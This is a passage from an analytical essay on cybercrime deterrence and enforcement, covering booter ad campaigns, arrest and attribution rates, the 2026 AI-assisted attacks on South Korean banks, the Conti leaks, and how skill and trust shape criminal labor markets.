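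This is a striking result for so little money, but similar campaigns have mostly failed to reproduce it. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) evaluated seven of them in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden in 2021 and 2022. It used the same decoy servers and, like the Buenos Aires study, a difference-in-differences design, comparing these countries with similar ones that ran no ads. Attacks on Portugal fell by 36 percent, but attacks rose by 30 percent during one of the two Dutch campaigns studied. The other five estimates ranged from a 27 percent fall to a 14 percent rise, and none was statistically significant.

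These figures look more like noise than deterrence, but they don't rule out a small effect. In one booter's records, only 48 percent of the attacks on the Netherlands came from inside the country. If the ads had deterred a fifth of Dutch customers, attacks on Dutch targets would have fallen by only about 10 percent, too little to show up in such variable data. Moneva and Leukfeldt also point out that during the British campaign, NCA officers were visiting young people at home and inviting them to workshops. Those visits may have caused some or all of the effect attributed to the ads.

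A visit is a much more convincing threat than an ad because it shows that the police know a person's name and address. One former operator told Collier and colleagues that he quit after American police sent him a direct message. He thought such messages would work better than arrests, especially on younger people, who might see them as a second chance.

In their 2019 paper, Collier and colleagues doubt that any of this is "classical" deterrence, in which people weigh a risk. They think the ads worked by undermining a belief, common among booter users, that the attacks are harmless and effectively legal. The disagreement is partly about words, because someone who thinks an act is legal puts the chance of conviction at zero, and learning otherwise raises that estimate, as Becker's rule requires. But if the ads worked by correcting a mistaken belief, the same approach would work only on people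 who hold that belief, and few ransomware affiliates can believe that extortion is legal.

Warnings have had weaker effects on people who have already broken into a computer, as in the banner experiment by Maimon and colleagues. In a later study that Maimon reviews, Testa and colleagues (2017) found that the banner made no overall difference to whether intruders explored the system or changed its file permissions, but it substantially reduced both among intruders without administrator privileges. In another experiment from that review, clear signs of surveillance made intruders more likely to erase their tracks, so warnings can also lead them to be more careful.

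Moneva and Leukfeldt note critics' objection that decoys cannot distinguish people from automated programs, which applies to all of these experiments. When a program ignores a banner, we learn nothing about whether its owner fears arrest. If many of the recorded intruders were programs, the experiments understate how much people react.

### Joining the Budapest Convention

The Convention on Cybercrime, usually called the Budapest Convention, is a 2001 treaty that aligns national laws on cybercrime and commits members to help with each other's investigations. Hui, Kim and Wang (2017) tested whether enforcing it reduced denial-of-service attacks, using records from 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. Attacks on countries that enforced the treaty fell by at least 11.8 percent. According to Singapore Management University's summary of the research, the effect disappeared where countries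 were unwilling to cooperate fully with investigators abroad.

The study also found that attacks were displaced to countries that did not enforce the treaty. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2017) cites this as a reason for a unified international effort. The 11.8 percent reduction therefore applies only to members, and the worldwide reduction must be smaller.

The displacement does, however, suggest that some attackers feared the police. Attackers who had lost their tools could not have turned them on another country, so it seems that some kept their tools and chose victims whose police were less able to pursue them. Better defenses in the member countries could also have pushed attacks elsewhere, but the finding about cooperation makes this explanation less likely, because refusing to help foreign police does not obviously weaken a country's networks.

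This is the best evidence in the research that distant attackers respond to legal risk, but the data predate nearly all of the booter market, and countries did not join the treaty at random. Maimon adds that the study relied on attack records collected by others, which makes its measurements harder to check.

### Professionals, and novices with AI

Professional criminals differ from booter customers, so most of these results are poor guides to how professionals behave. A teenager who knocks a rival out of a game gains a few minutes' satisfaction, so a small risk or inconvenience may stop him. A professional has income at stake, knows that the work is illegal and has often arranged to live or host servers beyond the reach of the police investigating him. He is probably more like the booter operators who came back after the second wave. The ransomware group LockBit, for example, resurfaced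 a week after an international police operation against it, as Vu and colleagues note. Publicity may even help established sellers. In research that Collier and colleagues cite, high-profile sentences seem to have increased the revenue of online drug markets.

The results should apply better to novices who rely on AI to attack. Many of them will probably be young, curious and only loosely attached to crime, like booter customers. A visit from the police might well stop someone who has just begun. But these novices may stand to gain much more than booter customers do. If AI lets a novice extort money from a company, the temptation is closer to what a professional faces.

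The measures that worked best against booters also relied on features of the market that AI could remove. Seizures worked because thousands of customers depended on a few services, and those services depended on a few server managers who were hard to replace. A novice who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on his own computer has no seller for police to shut down or discredit. An AI agent might also take over the tedious server work that made booter staff quit, letting the surviving operators rebuild without them. Search advertisements reach people who start by searching Google, and would miss anyone who asked a model instead. None of the studies tests these possibilities, because their most recent attack data end in 2023.

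Vu and colleagues argue that police would have a significant success if they could turn denial-of-service attacks from a mass market back into something only skilled individuals do. That would leave far fewer attackers, as long as skill stayed scarce. If AI supplies the skill, closing the market would reduce their number much less, and police would have to rely more on fear of being caught, the deterrent for which the booter studies give the weakest evidence.

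## How often are attackers identified and caught?

A cybercrime case passes through several stages before anyone goes to prison, and cases drop out at every stage. The victim has to notice the attack and report it. Investigators have to trace it to particular machines, then to a group or a state, and finally to a named person. Police who can reach that person have to arrest them, and a court has to convict.

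American cybercrime cases are hard to follow from complaint to prosecution because the records are kept in separate systems. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes one website for complaints from the public, another for incident reports, a national system for state and local police, and separate case files for investigators and prosecutors. Until 2021, according to the National Academies, the main national police statistics also had no code for cybercrime among the offenses known to police. Police could record it as a kind of fraud or under "all other offenses", but those entries counted only arrests, so the figures did not show how many crimes had taken place.

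Police never hear about many cases. *To Catch a Hacker*, a 2018 paper by Eoyang, Peters and colleagues published by the American think tank Third Way, cites an FBI estimate that victims report only 15 percent of frauds. The rate may be different for hacking. A company that loses its files to ransomware will almost certainly notice, but it may prefer not to report the attack.

### The 0.3 percent estimate

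The most widely quoted enforcement rate, from the same paper, is that about 0.3 percent of cybercrimes reported in the United States lead to an arrest. This is the number of arrests in 2016 divided by the 298,728 complaints that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received that year.

No agency had a complete count of the arrests, so Eoyang and colleagues estimated the total. State and local police recorded 581 arrests for hacking in 2016, and the Secret Service reported 251 for cybercrime. The FBI had stopped publishing its own figure, so Eoyang and colleagues assumed it was similar to those for the two previous years, which were 105 and 49. The total is therefore between 881 and 937 arrests. The paper gives 871 to 927, but this error barely changes the rate.

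The denominator makes a great deal of difference. Most of the arrests were for hacking, but the complaints cover internet crime of every kind, including ordinary fraud. Eoyang and colleagues thought that at most 193,700 of them could credibly be described as serious attempts to breach a person's or an organization's data. They listed four examples (identity theft, personal data breaches, ransomware and malware), which together account for 49,907 complaints. The same arrests give very different rates depending on which incidents go underneath them:

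| Incidents counted, 2016 | Number | Arrests per 100 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| All complaints, adjusted for unreported crimes | about 1.8 million | 0.05 |
| All complaints | 298,728 | 0.29–0.31 |
| Complaints that might involve a breach | 193,700 | 0.45–0.48 |
| The four listed categories | 49,907 | 1.8–1.9 |

The last two rates are probably too high, because some of the Secret Service's arrests must have been for other kinds of cybercrime. The first relies on applying the reporting rate for fraud to everything else.

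The count of arrests is also incomplete. The 581 arrests come from 6,849 state and local agencies, well short of all the police forces in the country, and exclude arrests by foreign police. Some of the people arrested were probably never named in a complaint to the FBI's center, since victims can go straight to the local police. The 0.3 percent is therefore a ratio of two loosely related numbers, not the probability that a given complaint ends in an arrest.

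Eoyang and colleagues compare their rate with the 2016 clearance rates for other crimes, which were about 18 percent for property crime and 46 percent for violent crime. A clearance rate is the share of cases that police solve by arresting and charging someone, so a burglar who admits to 20 burglaries can clear 20 cases. The cybercrime estimate would count a hacker arrested for 20 crimes only once. If each arrested hacker had been responsible for 20 complaints, police would have solved about 6 percent of cases, which is still poor but much closer to the rate for property crime.

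Convictions are even harder to count. The FBI reported nine convictions in 2016 from cases it developed out of complaints to the center, down from 19 the year before. That count leaves out everyone convicted after an investigation that began some other way.

The estimate covers a single year and is out of date. Third Way's *2020 Reader's Guide to Understanding the US Cyber Enforcement Architecture and Budget* repeated the rate as 3 in 1,000 "on average", which suggests it was based on several years of data. Complaints have more than tripled since the year the estimate covers. The FBI received over a million in 2025, with reported losses of $20.87 billion, according to TechTarget's *The prosecution gap*. American police would have had to make more than 3,000 comparable arrests that year to keep the rate at 0.3 percent. The most recent government analysis TechTarget could find of the outcomes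 of such cases in federal court dates from September 2024.

### The risk to someone who keeps offending

An attacker who commits one crime and stops faces a very different risk from one who attacks every week. If each attack carries the same independent chance of arrest, a, the chance of at least one arrest over n attacks is

1 − (1 − a)^n

With a at 0.3 percent, the chance of arrest is 3 percent after 10 attacks, 26 percent after 100 and 50 percent after 231.

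Counting people instead of attacks leads to the same conclusion. If each offender in 2016 was behind 50 of the complaints, an illustrative figure, then about 6,000 people were responsible for all of them, and 900 arrests would mean that police caught 15 percent of offenders that year. Nobody knows the true number of complaints per offender, so the true annual risk of arrest is also unknown, but it is almost certainly well above 0.3 percent for people who make a living from cybercrime.

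The average also combines countries with very different rates. If American police and their allies could not reach the people behind 90 percent of the complaints, the rate would be zero for those people and 3 percent per complaint for everyone else. An offender who knows which group he is in can judge his risk by that group's rate instead of the average.

Crime can be worthwhile even for an offender who is likely to be arrested eventually, because he keeps making money until then. Under Becker's rule, an offender compares what one more attack brings in with what it adds to the expected punishment. If a conviction is as bad as losing $500,000, as in the earlier invented example, a 0.3 percent chance of conviction per attack adds only $1,500. Courts also don't multiply sentences by the number of victims, so someone who has already attacked a hundred companies has less to fear from attacking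 another.

AI agents that can attack many companies in one campaign may weaken deterrence. If the risk of arrest depends mainly on how many campaigns an attacker runs, each additional victim adds almost no legal risk. But a large campaign also leaves more traces and gives police a stronger reason to investigate.

### From an address to a name

South Korean police recorded about 3,500 hacking cases a year between 2020 and 2025 and solved 22.8 percent of them, or roughly 800 a year, according to Seoul Shinmun (2026), in *한 해 3500건 발생해도, 해킹 검거율 고작 23%*. That rate is far higher than the American estimate, probably mostly because the two are calculated differently. The Korean figure is the share of recorded cases that police solved, whereas the American one divides the number of people arrested by complaints of all kinds. Many of the solved Korean cases also probably involved offenders inside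 the country.

The record against attackers abroad is much worse. The Korea Times' *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026) gives figures that a Korean lawmaker obtained from the financial regulator. Between the start of 2024 and October 8, 2026, financial companies reported 18 attacks that seemed to come from overseas, and investigators had identified the attackers in only two. In both cases, they identified a ransomware group rather than a person. One of these groups, Gunra, had disrupted a major insurer's operations for 64 hours.

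In 13 of the other 16 cases, investigators had little more than an internet address that seemed to be abroad, in countries including China, the United States, Bulgaria and Vietnam. In the remaining three, they did not even know the country. An address identifies a connection, and the attacker may have rented the machine behind it or be passing traffic through it. Some of the 16 attacks were probably only days old when the regulator counted them, so the final rate may be higher than 2 in 18.

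Politically important attacks receive more attention, but naming the attacker can still take years. The *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*, which the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) compiles from public sources, covers 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024, or about 137 a year, so it is a selection of notable cases. A significant number of the attributions in the dataset came long after the attack, some of them 50 months or more later.

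Attribution also depends heavily on who investigates. American agencies and companies make the most attributions. Within the European Union, the largest share comes from Slovakia, because one large security company is headquartered there. A country without such a company might suffer just as many attacks but name far fewer attackers.

Governments can strengthen an accusation by making it jointly, but in 2025 they did not do so for any incident aimed at the EU, according to EuRepoC's *Cyber Activity Balance 2025*. The report attributes this to poor coordination in the face of complex threats.

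Identifying attackers may not lead to their arrest. When Eoyang and colleagues wrote their paper, the people behind the SamSam ransomware were still unknown. The attackers had collected an estimated $6 million since 2015, and one of their victims, the city of Atlanta, was expecting to spend $17 million on its response. Within months, American prosecutors charged two Iranian men, but they were in Iran, where American police could not arrest them.

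### Two hackers within reach

Two young hackers' cases went through every stage, from identification to sentencing by American courts in 2026. Tyler Buchanan, from Scotland, belonged to Scattered Spider, a loose group of mostly young English speakers who tricked companies' employees into giving up their passwords. The charges against him covered a scheme that ran from September 2021 to April 2023. Investigators found that the account behind the group's fake login pages had been used from an internet address that British police traced to Buchanan. Spanish police arrested him in mid-2024 as he was about to fly from Mallorca to Italy, and Spain extradited him in April 2025.

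Prosecutors said that Cameron Wagenius, then an American soldier, and others stole data from at least 10 organizations, including telephone companies, and tried to extort at least $1 million between April 2023 and December 2024. He boasted about the thefts online under a nickname. Federal agents arrested him in Texas in December 2024. By then he had searched the internet for countries that would not extradite him to the United States, so he evidently knew that his risk of prosecution depended on where he lived.

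Both men were skilled enough to rob large companies but gave themselves away through ordinary carelessness. They were also easy to reach once investigators had their names, since one traveled through Spain and the other was in the army. We can't infer anything about the overall arrest rate from two people chosen because police caught them.

The delays are more informative. Buchanan remained free for almost three years after the scheme began, and Wagenius for about 20 months. If offenders discount punishment by 20 percent for each year of delay, as in the earlier example about long sentences, an arrest almost three years away deters only a little over half as much as an immediate one. Each man then waited more than a year in custody for his sentence, so incapacitation began with the arrest.

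### The attacks on South Korean banks

In late September and early October 2026, someone used AI to break into a series of South Korean financial companies and copy their customers' data. Shinhan Bank reported that the breach exposed the names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 customers, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026). KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89. By October 22, regulators had confirmed incidents at 16 financial companies, exposing information about roughly 100,000 people, according to *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026). The same attacker may not have been responsible for all 16.

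The American security company CrowdStrike published an investigation on October 7. It found that the attacker had used ARTEX, a free Chinese program that directs AI models through a penetration test, an attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. ARTEX ran mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The attacker also used other Chinese and American models through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

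Adam Meyers, who heads the CrowdStrike team, described the attacker as relatively unskilled. When Moon asked what the AI had made possible, Meyers answered, "All of it." He also blamed the companies, several of which had poorly protected their supporting systems for employees or loan brokers. But the Korean security company S2W said only an official investigation could establish whether AI had carried out the data theft itself.

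CrowdStrike learned so much because the attacker had left records of the AI sessions in an open folder on a server. Kim and Choi (2026), in *금융권 해킹 연루 AI 도구, 수백 대 서버서 포착*, report that the folder held Claude Code conversations and the settings for ARTEX. In one conversation, the attacker asked where people usually sell leaked Korean data and asked for help finding Telegram groups that trade in it.

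In another, the attacker asked for a résumé for a security researcher that listed the results of the hacking. The attacker supplied initials, a Telegram account, South China University of Technology as the place of education, and Maoming, in Guangdong province, as the place of residence. The attacker first gave a birth date in September 2007, which would make the person 19, and later gave an age of 26.

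CrowdStrike thought the details probably belonged to the attacker but said they could not definitively identify anyone, according to The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026). It had only "moderate confidence" that the attacker spoke Chinese and probably wanted money.

The conflicting ages cast only limited doubt on the identification, because people often exaggerate on résumés and a 19-year-old who wants a job has an obvious reason to claim to be 26. But someone who wanted to mislead investigators could also have invented the person. The Telegram name is better evidence, because CrowdStrike found it in other activity, including a suspected attack on a Chinese payment platform. An identity made up for the bank attacks would be unlikely to have that history, although the attacker could have borrowed a real person's name.

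Korean police began a preliminary inquiry on October 1, the day the attacks appeared in the news, and opened a formal investigation on October 6. Three days later they enlarged the team from 28 to 43 people, adding specialists in digital forensics and international cooperation, according to Jhoo (2026), in *Police expand financial hacking probe team to 43, add forensic specialists*. The police may not get to finish the case, because the chief of the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency, which opened on October 2, can take over a cybercrime investigation at any point.

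Police found 28 internet addresses connected to the attacks, but most of them hid the attacker's real location. Jeong (2026), in *韓 금융사 해킹 악용 정황 'ARTEX'는 中 AI 보안도구*, reported that an earlier count of about 20 addresses spanned more than ten countries, including the United States, Japan and Germany. Korean police would need help from several foreign governments or companies to trace them all. No arrest had been publicly reported by early December 2026.

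### What AI removes and what it leaves behind

As Murphy and Stone expected, AI seems to be removing some of the habits that give attackers away, such as clumsy language. The Korean security company Genians found documents, apparently written with AI, that attackers had sent to trick people into opening malicious files. The language was natural and the layout resembled real business papers. Even so, Genians found several signs that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, had been experimenting with AI tools.

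Shared tools make attackers harder to tell apart. A program that only one group has ever used is strong evidence of that group's involvement. ARTEX is available to anyone, and S2W found hundreds of servers around the world running it, so finding it on a server is little help in identifying who controls the server. The IP addresses used in the bank attacks were not much help either, since most had almost no record of earlier malicious use. AI had little to do with this, because the attacker switched between rented servers and commercial services that hide a user's address, as criminals did long before they had AI.

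Using an AI agent also creates a new kind of evidence, because the attacker has to tell it what to do. The files an intruder leaves on a victim's network may show how the attack worked but usually reveal little about the intruder's plans. The Korean sessions revealed the attacker's language, an apparent intention to sell the data and perhaps a home town. An attacker can use AI to write flawless Korean to the victim but may still instruct it in Chinese. Records of these instructions might be even more useful in court than in the search for a suspect, since they could help prosecutors prove that a break-in was deliberate.

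This evidence helps only if investigators can obtain it. The attacker may keep a copy, as happened here, and a company that runs a model may have records of the conversations and of who paid for the account. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private machine and deletes the sessions leaves neither kind of record. Genians found signs that Kimsuky had tried open-weight models. Even when a company has records, police may have to request them from another country. The models used in the bank attacks came from China and the United States.

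People can also easily overestimate how often attackers leave such records, because the cases that become public in detail tend to be those in which somebody was careless. If the attacker had closed the folder, police would have been left with 28 mostly useless addresses, and the case would have resembled the unsolved ones in the regulator's figures.

AI probably makes careful attackers harder to identify and careless novices easier. A novice who uses AI to break into a bank does not automatically gain the caution of someone who has spent years avoiding the police. This advantage for investigators may be temporary, since closing a folder takes no expertise and the publicity about this case will have taught other attackers to do it.

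The number of attacks may matter more than the evidence each one leaves. Korea assigned 43 people to a single series of thefts. If AI lets many more people carry out attacks like these, police won't be able to give each one the same attention, and the share they solve could fall even if the typical attacker leaves better evidence than before.

Identifying the attacker would not by itself put anyone in custody either. If the person does live in Guangdong, an arrest is up to the Chinese police, who may have little interest in protecting Korean banks. They might care more about the suspected attack on the Chinese payment platform.

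## Is expert skill the scarce input in cybercrime?

Weak enforcement would do less harm if hardly anyone knew how to carry out an attack. Murphy and Stone think skilled attackers are scarce, while Hughes and colleagues think most cybercrime needs little skill. Both could be right, because a profitable operation involves many kinds of work and only some of it is difficult. The sociologist Lusthaus (2025) describes this division of labor in *The Cybercrime Industry*, using interviews with almost 250 people in 20 countries, most of them police officers and security professionals. Leaked records from the ransomware group Conti provide much of the detail.

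| Job | Skill it needs | How criminals get it done |
|---|---|---|
| Finding unknown flaws and building attacks on them | Rare | Pay a very high price, or find an easier way in |
| Writing malicious software | Ordinary professional programming | Hire coders, or become an affiliate and use a group's software |
| Getting into a network | Varies widely | Buy access from a broker, or use stolen passwords |
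| Taking control of the whole network | Training in breaking into systems | Hire penetration testers, or recruit affiliates |
| Running servers | Routine administration by reliable people | Rent capacity from another service |
| Customer support and forum moderation | Little | Use low-paid or unpaid staff |
| Negotiating with victims | Persuasion, and research into the victim's finances | Pay staff a commission |
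| Laundering the money | Often almost no technical skill | Pay people to move or withdraw it |

Someone with money can buy or rent nearly everything in the table, provided they can find sellers who won't cheat them.

### What the rarest expertise earns

A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. In 2024 Crowdfense, a company that buys attacks based on zero-days, was offering $5 million to $7 million for one that worked on iPhones and up to $3 million for one on the Chrome browser, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026). A single flaw is rarely worth that much. The money is for exclusive use of a reliable attack, which may require several flaws in combination. Prices have risen as manufacturers have made their products harder to break into, as we would expect if the necessary skill is scarce.

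Most cybercriminals can do without expert skill. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 review of data breaches, in which attackers got in by abusing login details in 22 percent of cases, exploiting a software flaw in 20 percent and phishing in 16 percent. The security company Mandiant put exploitation higher, at 33 percent of the cases where it could identify how attackers got in. Both exploitation figures include flaws that the maker had already fixed but the victim had not patched. Google counted only 90 flaws that attackers of any kind used in 2025 before a fix was available, known as zero-days.

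High prices also give the best researchers a good reason to stay out of crime. They can sell their work to companies that openly advertise for it, or report flaws to a product's maker for a reward. Google paid more than $17 million in such rewards in 2025. So the people with the rarest skill probably have the best alternatives to cybercrime, and most cybercriminals operate without their help.

The Crowdfense prices date from before AI models began finding flaws in large numbers. Pesoli and colleagues argue that cheaper bug-finding won't necessarily lower the price of a reliable attack by as much, because most of the flaws a model reports would take much more work to turn into a working attack. Their argument is based on incentives, and a fall in Crowdfense's prices would be better evidence of what AI has changed.

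### Skilled people without good jobs

Lower down the scale, the supply of skill to cybercrime seems to depend heavily on whether good lawful jobs are available. Lusthaus found that Russia, Ukraine and some of their neighbors train many very capable technical graduates but offer them few good jobs. A few large companies with state connections dominate the technology sector, and new firms struggle to raise money. Some people with a talent for business therefore start criminal companies, and programmers join them. A former American agent thought that many Eastern European cybercriminals would have accepted a lawful opportunity "in a heartbeat."

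These people resemble the programmer in the earlier invented example, who offends in a poor job market because the lawful alternative is worth so little. But only 20 of the people Lusthaus interviewed were former cybercriminals, and offenders have an obvious motive to blame the job market. The investigators had less reason to make excuses for them, although some of the interviews Lusthaus cites on this point date back to 2013.

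If Lusthaus is right, skilled offenders should cluster where good training meets bad jobs. Bruce, Lusthaus and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index*, surveyed 92 specialists who track cybercriminals for a living. For each of five kinds of profit-driven cybercrime, the specialists named up to five countries as the most significant sources. They then rated the offenders in those countries from 1 to 10 for impact, professionalism and technical skill. A country's score for one kind of crime is

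score = average rating × share of specialists who named the country × 10

If half of the specialists named a country and gave it an average rating of 8, it would score 40. The overall index combines the five kinds of crime in a similar way.

| Country | Overall index | Impact | Technical skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 58.4 | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| Ukraine | 36.4 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| United States | 25.0 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
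| Nigeria | 21.3 | 8.3 | 5.8 |
| Ghana | 3.6 | 8.6 | 6.1 |
| Moldova | 2.6 | 7.4 | 7.6 |

Russia and Ukraine lead the index by a wide margin, as Lusthaus's account of underpaid programmers predicts, and the specialists rated offenders from even tiny Moldova as more skilled than those from the United States. But the United States came fourth, even though its programmers are the best paid in the world. Russia is also a safe haven for cybercriminals, so the index can't show how much of the clustering comes from bad jobs and how much from the absence of any real risk of arrest.

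The ratings for Nigeria and Ghana fit worst with the idea that skill limits cybercrime. Their offenders scored far lower for technical skill than Ukraine's, yet about the same for impact. They specialize in scams, which depend on deceiving people. For attacks and extortion, the category that includes ransomware, Russia scored 81, Ukraine 51 and Nigeria 8. Technical skill therefore seems to matter for breaking into computers but much less for making money online. The ratings are opinions, though, and some of the specialists who gave them told Bruce and colleagues they weren't sure what "impact" meant.

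People also learn from those around them. Lusthaus and his colleague Federico Varese studied Râmnicu Vâlcea, a Romanian town known for internet fraud. According to the University of Oxford, one person they spoke to described a scam spreading between neighbors "like a disease". The average Romanian salary at the time was $470 a month, Firstpost's *cyber criminals and hackers are not as anonymous as we think* reported, and fraud tempted people who couldn't get jobs at the country's successful technology companies. Low pay can't fully explain the town's fraud, because many Romanian towns were just as poor. Neighbors who could teach the trade may have mattered as much, and local corruption seems to have helped.

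### What Conti paid its staff

On February 25, 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, Conti announced its support for the Russian government. A Ukrainian security researcher responded by leaking the group's internal chats, including more than 168,000 messages from one server alone. The chats show how much Conti, a large criminal employer, was willing to pay for skill.

According to Krebs on Security (2022), Conti grew from 62 employees in mid-July 2021 to 87 by the end of the month, and most earned only $1,000 to $2,000 a month. When the group advertised jobs at $2,000, forum users commented that it was recruiting "galley slaves". A manager known as Mango replied that good coders could earn $5,000 to $10,000. Crowdfense was offering $5 million for an attack on iPhones, which is more than 200 years of pay at $2,000 a month.

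Yet Conti struggled to fill its jobs. Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group* (2022) describes how the group paid for access to a stolen database of résumés from a Russian recruitment site, and how its recruiters complained about the number of unsuitable candidates. Employees who referred a coder could earn a bonus equal to the coder's monthly salary. Rival groups tried to poach some of Conti's best people, and many junior staff burned out and left.

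A business that is desperate for workers usually raises their pay, and Conti could probably have afforded to. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) traced $104.4 million in known and likely ransoms to Conti and its predecessor, Ryuk, and $21.9 million in salaries. The ransoms include the affiliates' shares, so the difference is not profit. Still, the leaders' reluctance to pay more suggests they didn't expect another coder to bring in much extra money. Or they may just have been bad managers. Conti repeatedly lost control of computers it had broken into because nobody had paid for a server or a domain name.

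The people who carried out the attacks earned much more. Gray and colleagues found 17 confirmed ransom payments that Conti had split with someone, presumably an affiliate. Conti kept between 5 and 40 percent, most often 20 percent, and the affiliate got the rest. If pay reflects scarcity, people who could take over a company's network were much harder to find than people who could write the software. But part of the affiliates' share compensated them for their risks and expenses. The security company KELA (2022) found that even Conti bought access to some networks from brokers.

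Some of Conti's programmers didn't know they were working for criminals. One, who had apparently built a large part of the group's malicious software, asked his manager why everyone was so secretive. The manager told him that the program analyzed advertising. Conti's leader, known as Stern, explained in another chat that when such employees found out, the group offered them a raise, and that by then most had stopped worrying about the consequences. The threat of prison can't deter people who think they have an ordinary job, so it may have had little effect on this part of Conti's labor supply.

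Those who did know were probably easier to hire away than successful affiliates. Someone earning $1,500 a month for dull work with no weekends off might well leave for a lawful job at $2,000. Better jobs in the region might therefore have raised Conti's costs considerably, even if no affiliate quit.

### Tedious work and ready-made tools

The dull work at Conti was typical of cybercrime. Collier, Clayton and colleagues, in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, interviewed people who ran booters and searched an archive of more than 70 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. Most of the work they found was maintenance, such as moving a website whenever its hosting company banned it, or answering customers who couldn't get an attack to start. Forum moderators worked for nothing or for about $20 a month. One former booter operator said that after almost a year he had "lost all motivation".

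Zeus, a program for robbing online bank accounts, appeared in 2007 and sold for several thousand dollars a copy until its source code leaked. People could then get it without paying a skilled programmer, but most of them didn't know how to adapt it to a particular bank, so they began paying others a monthly fee to set it up and maintain it.

According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, rental services can in principle reduce the skill a customer needs almost to zero. But someone still has to run these services. Booters were short of competent people to manage servers, and Collier and colleagues report that many groups hadn't automated this work because they lacked the technical skill. AI may therefore help cybercriminals more with ordinary system administration than with sophisticated new attacks. However, booters and forums are at the low end of the market,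 so the interviews are weak evidence about what a ransomware affiliate needs to know.

News reports give a very different impression, partly because almost every cybercrime is described as a "sophisticated attack". Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A "sophisticated attack"?*, argue that incentives lead those involved to describe very ordinary incidents this way. A company that has lost its customers' data, for instance, would rather blame a highly skilled attacker than an old password. Anyone who judges cybercriminals' skill from these descriptions will overestimate it.

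### Finding people to trust

Lusthaus is mainly interested in how criminals cooperate when they can't sue a partner who cheats them and often don't know the partner's real name. In the 1990s, most worked alone or in small groups. Around 2000, forums began keeping a permanent record of what people had said and sold. This let sellers build reputations, and trade grew quickly.

The police learned to exploit this. In the mid-2000s the FBI agent Keith Mularski went undercover on DarkMarket, then one of the leading English-language criminal markets, and became one of its administrators. Arrests followed, but Lusthaus thinks the loss of trust did more damage. Many experienced criminals retreated into small groups of people they already knew, which made them safer but limited how much business they could do.

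Trustworthy partners may therefore be scarcer than skilled ones. Every coder Conti hired was another person who might talk. Its recruiters removed names from résumés so that managers wouldn't learn who their staff were, and the group several times dismissed many employees at once after a security breach.

If this is right, AI could help criminals even when it is no better than the people it replaces and those people are already cheap to hire. A group that uses a model to write its software needs to hire fewer strangers, so the police have fewer people to turn into informants and the group has fewer partners who might steal from it.

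### How young people get involved

Many young offenders start for reasons other than money. New America's *The Rise of Youth Cybercrime* attributes most youth cybercrime to boredom, frustration, loneliness, and the wish to impress friends, and reports that belonging is a main motive in 55 to 75 percent of cases. It puts the average age at arrest in the United States at 19 for cybercrime, compared with 37 for crime in general. That average probably understates cybercriminals' typical age, because teenagers, who are careless and live with their parents, are easier to catch than older professionals, many of whom live where American police can't reach them.

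Recruitment usually happens in stages. A teenager asks for help with a video game, and someone friendly moves the conversation to private messages. The teenager is then asked for small favors, such as passing on a link or running a program whose purpose they may not know. Those who respond well are invited to a semi-private group, then get praise, a regular role and eventually access to more exclusive channels. New America concludes that a recruit's advancement depends more on who will vouch for them than on technical ability. The British teenager Arion Kurtaj began hacking at 11 and joined Lapsus$, a group that broke into several large technology companies partly through ordinary con tricks. His attack on the games company Rockstar cost it $5 million, and in 2023 a court sent him to a secure hospital.

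Becker's rule can accommodate such motives, since the gain from an offense includes prestige. But prestige and income depend on different things. Among hackers, prestige comes from technical mastery, and Collier and colleagues found that routine work earned so little respect that people gave it up. An attack that AI makes easy may also be less impressive. Some teenagers who would have spent years learning to hack might lose interest, while others who would never have learned might try it once. It's hard to guess which group is larger.

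Diversion programs try to give young offenders a lawful way to get the same satisfaction. The best known, Britain's Cyber Choices and the Dutch Hack_Right, steer young people toward legitimate technical work. Police from 26 countries now share their experience of such programs through a Dutch-led network. Lusthaus recommends diversion programs to the United States but says they need wider evaluation. In an earlier interview with the University of Oxford, he said he suspected some future offenders could be diverted, but acknowledged a lack of data and rigorous study.

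A low reoffending rate among participants wouldn't be enough to show that a program works. Many teenagers give up crime without help, and those who agree to attend a workshop are probably the most willing to stop. A convincing test would compare participants with similar offenders who had no place on a program, preferably with places assigned at random.

A conviction can also defeat the purpose of diversion. Lusthaus notes that some former offenders can't get security or technology jobs because of their records, which might push them back into crime, while many whom the police never caught now have good careers in the industry. In Becker's terms, punishment makes crime look riskier to others but lowers the convicted person's lawful earnings. Those lost earnings could be large for a talented 19-year-old with 40 years of work ahead, which is an argument for warning first-time offenders before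 prosecuting them.

### Professionals who turn to crime

Some offenders have excellent prospects for legal work. In 2025 American prosecutors charged Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin with attacking American companies. Goldberg had managed companies' responses to cyberattacks, and Martin had negotiated with ransomware groups on behalf of victims. They and a third man had used software from the ransomware group BlackCat in 2023. One victim paid about $1.2 million. BlackCat's administrators took 20 percent, and the three men shared the rest, which comes to about $320,000 each. Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty in December 2025.

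These men knew far more about ransomware than most criminals, and they still rented it. Their expertise probably helped them more in breaking into networks and judging what a victim would pay than in writing ransomware. The case also shows a weakness in the idea that a good salary keeps skilled people honest, because someone who attacks companies in the evenings can keep the day job and risks losing the salary only if convicted. If a conviction would cost such a person $2 million in lost freedom and earnings, a 16 percent chance of conviction would cancel out a gain of $320,000. A lower chance would leave the crime worthwhile for anyone without scruples.

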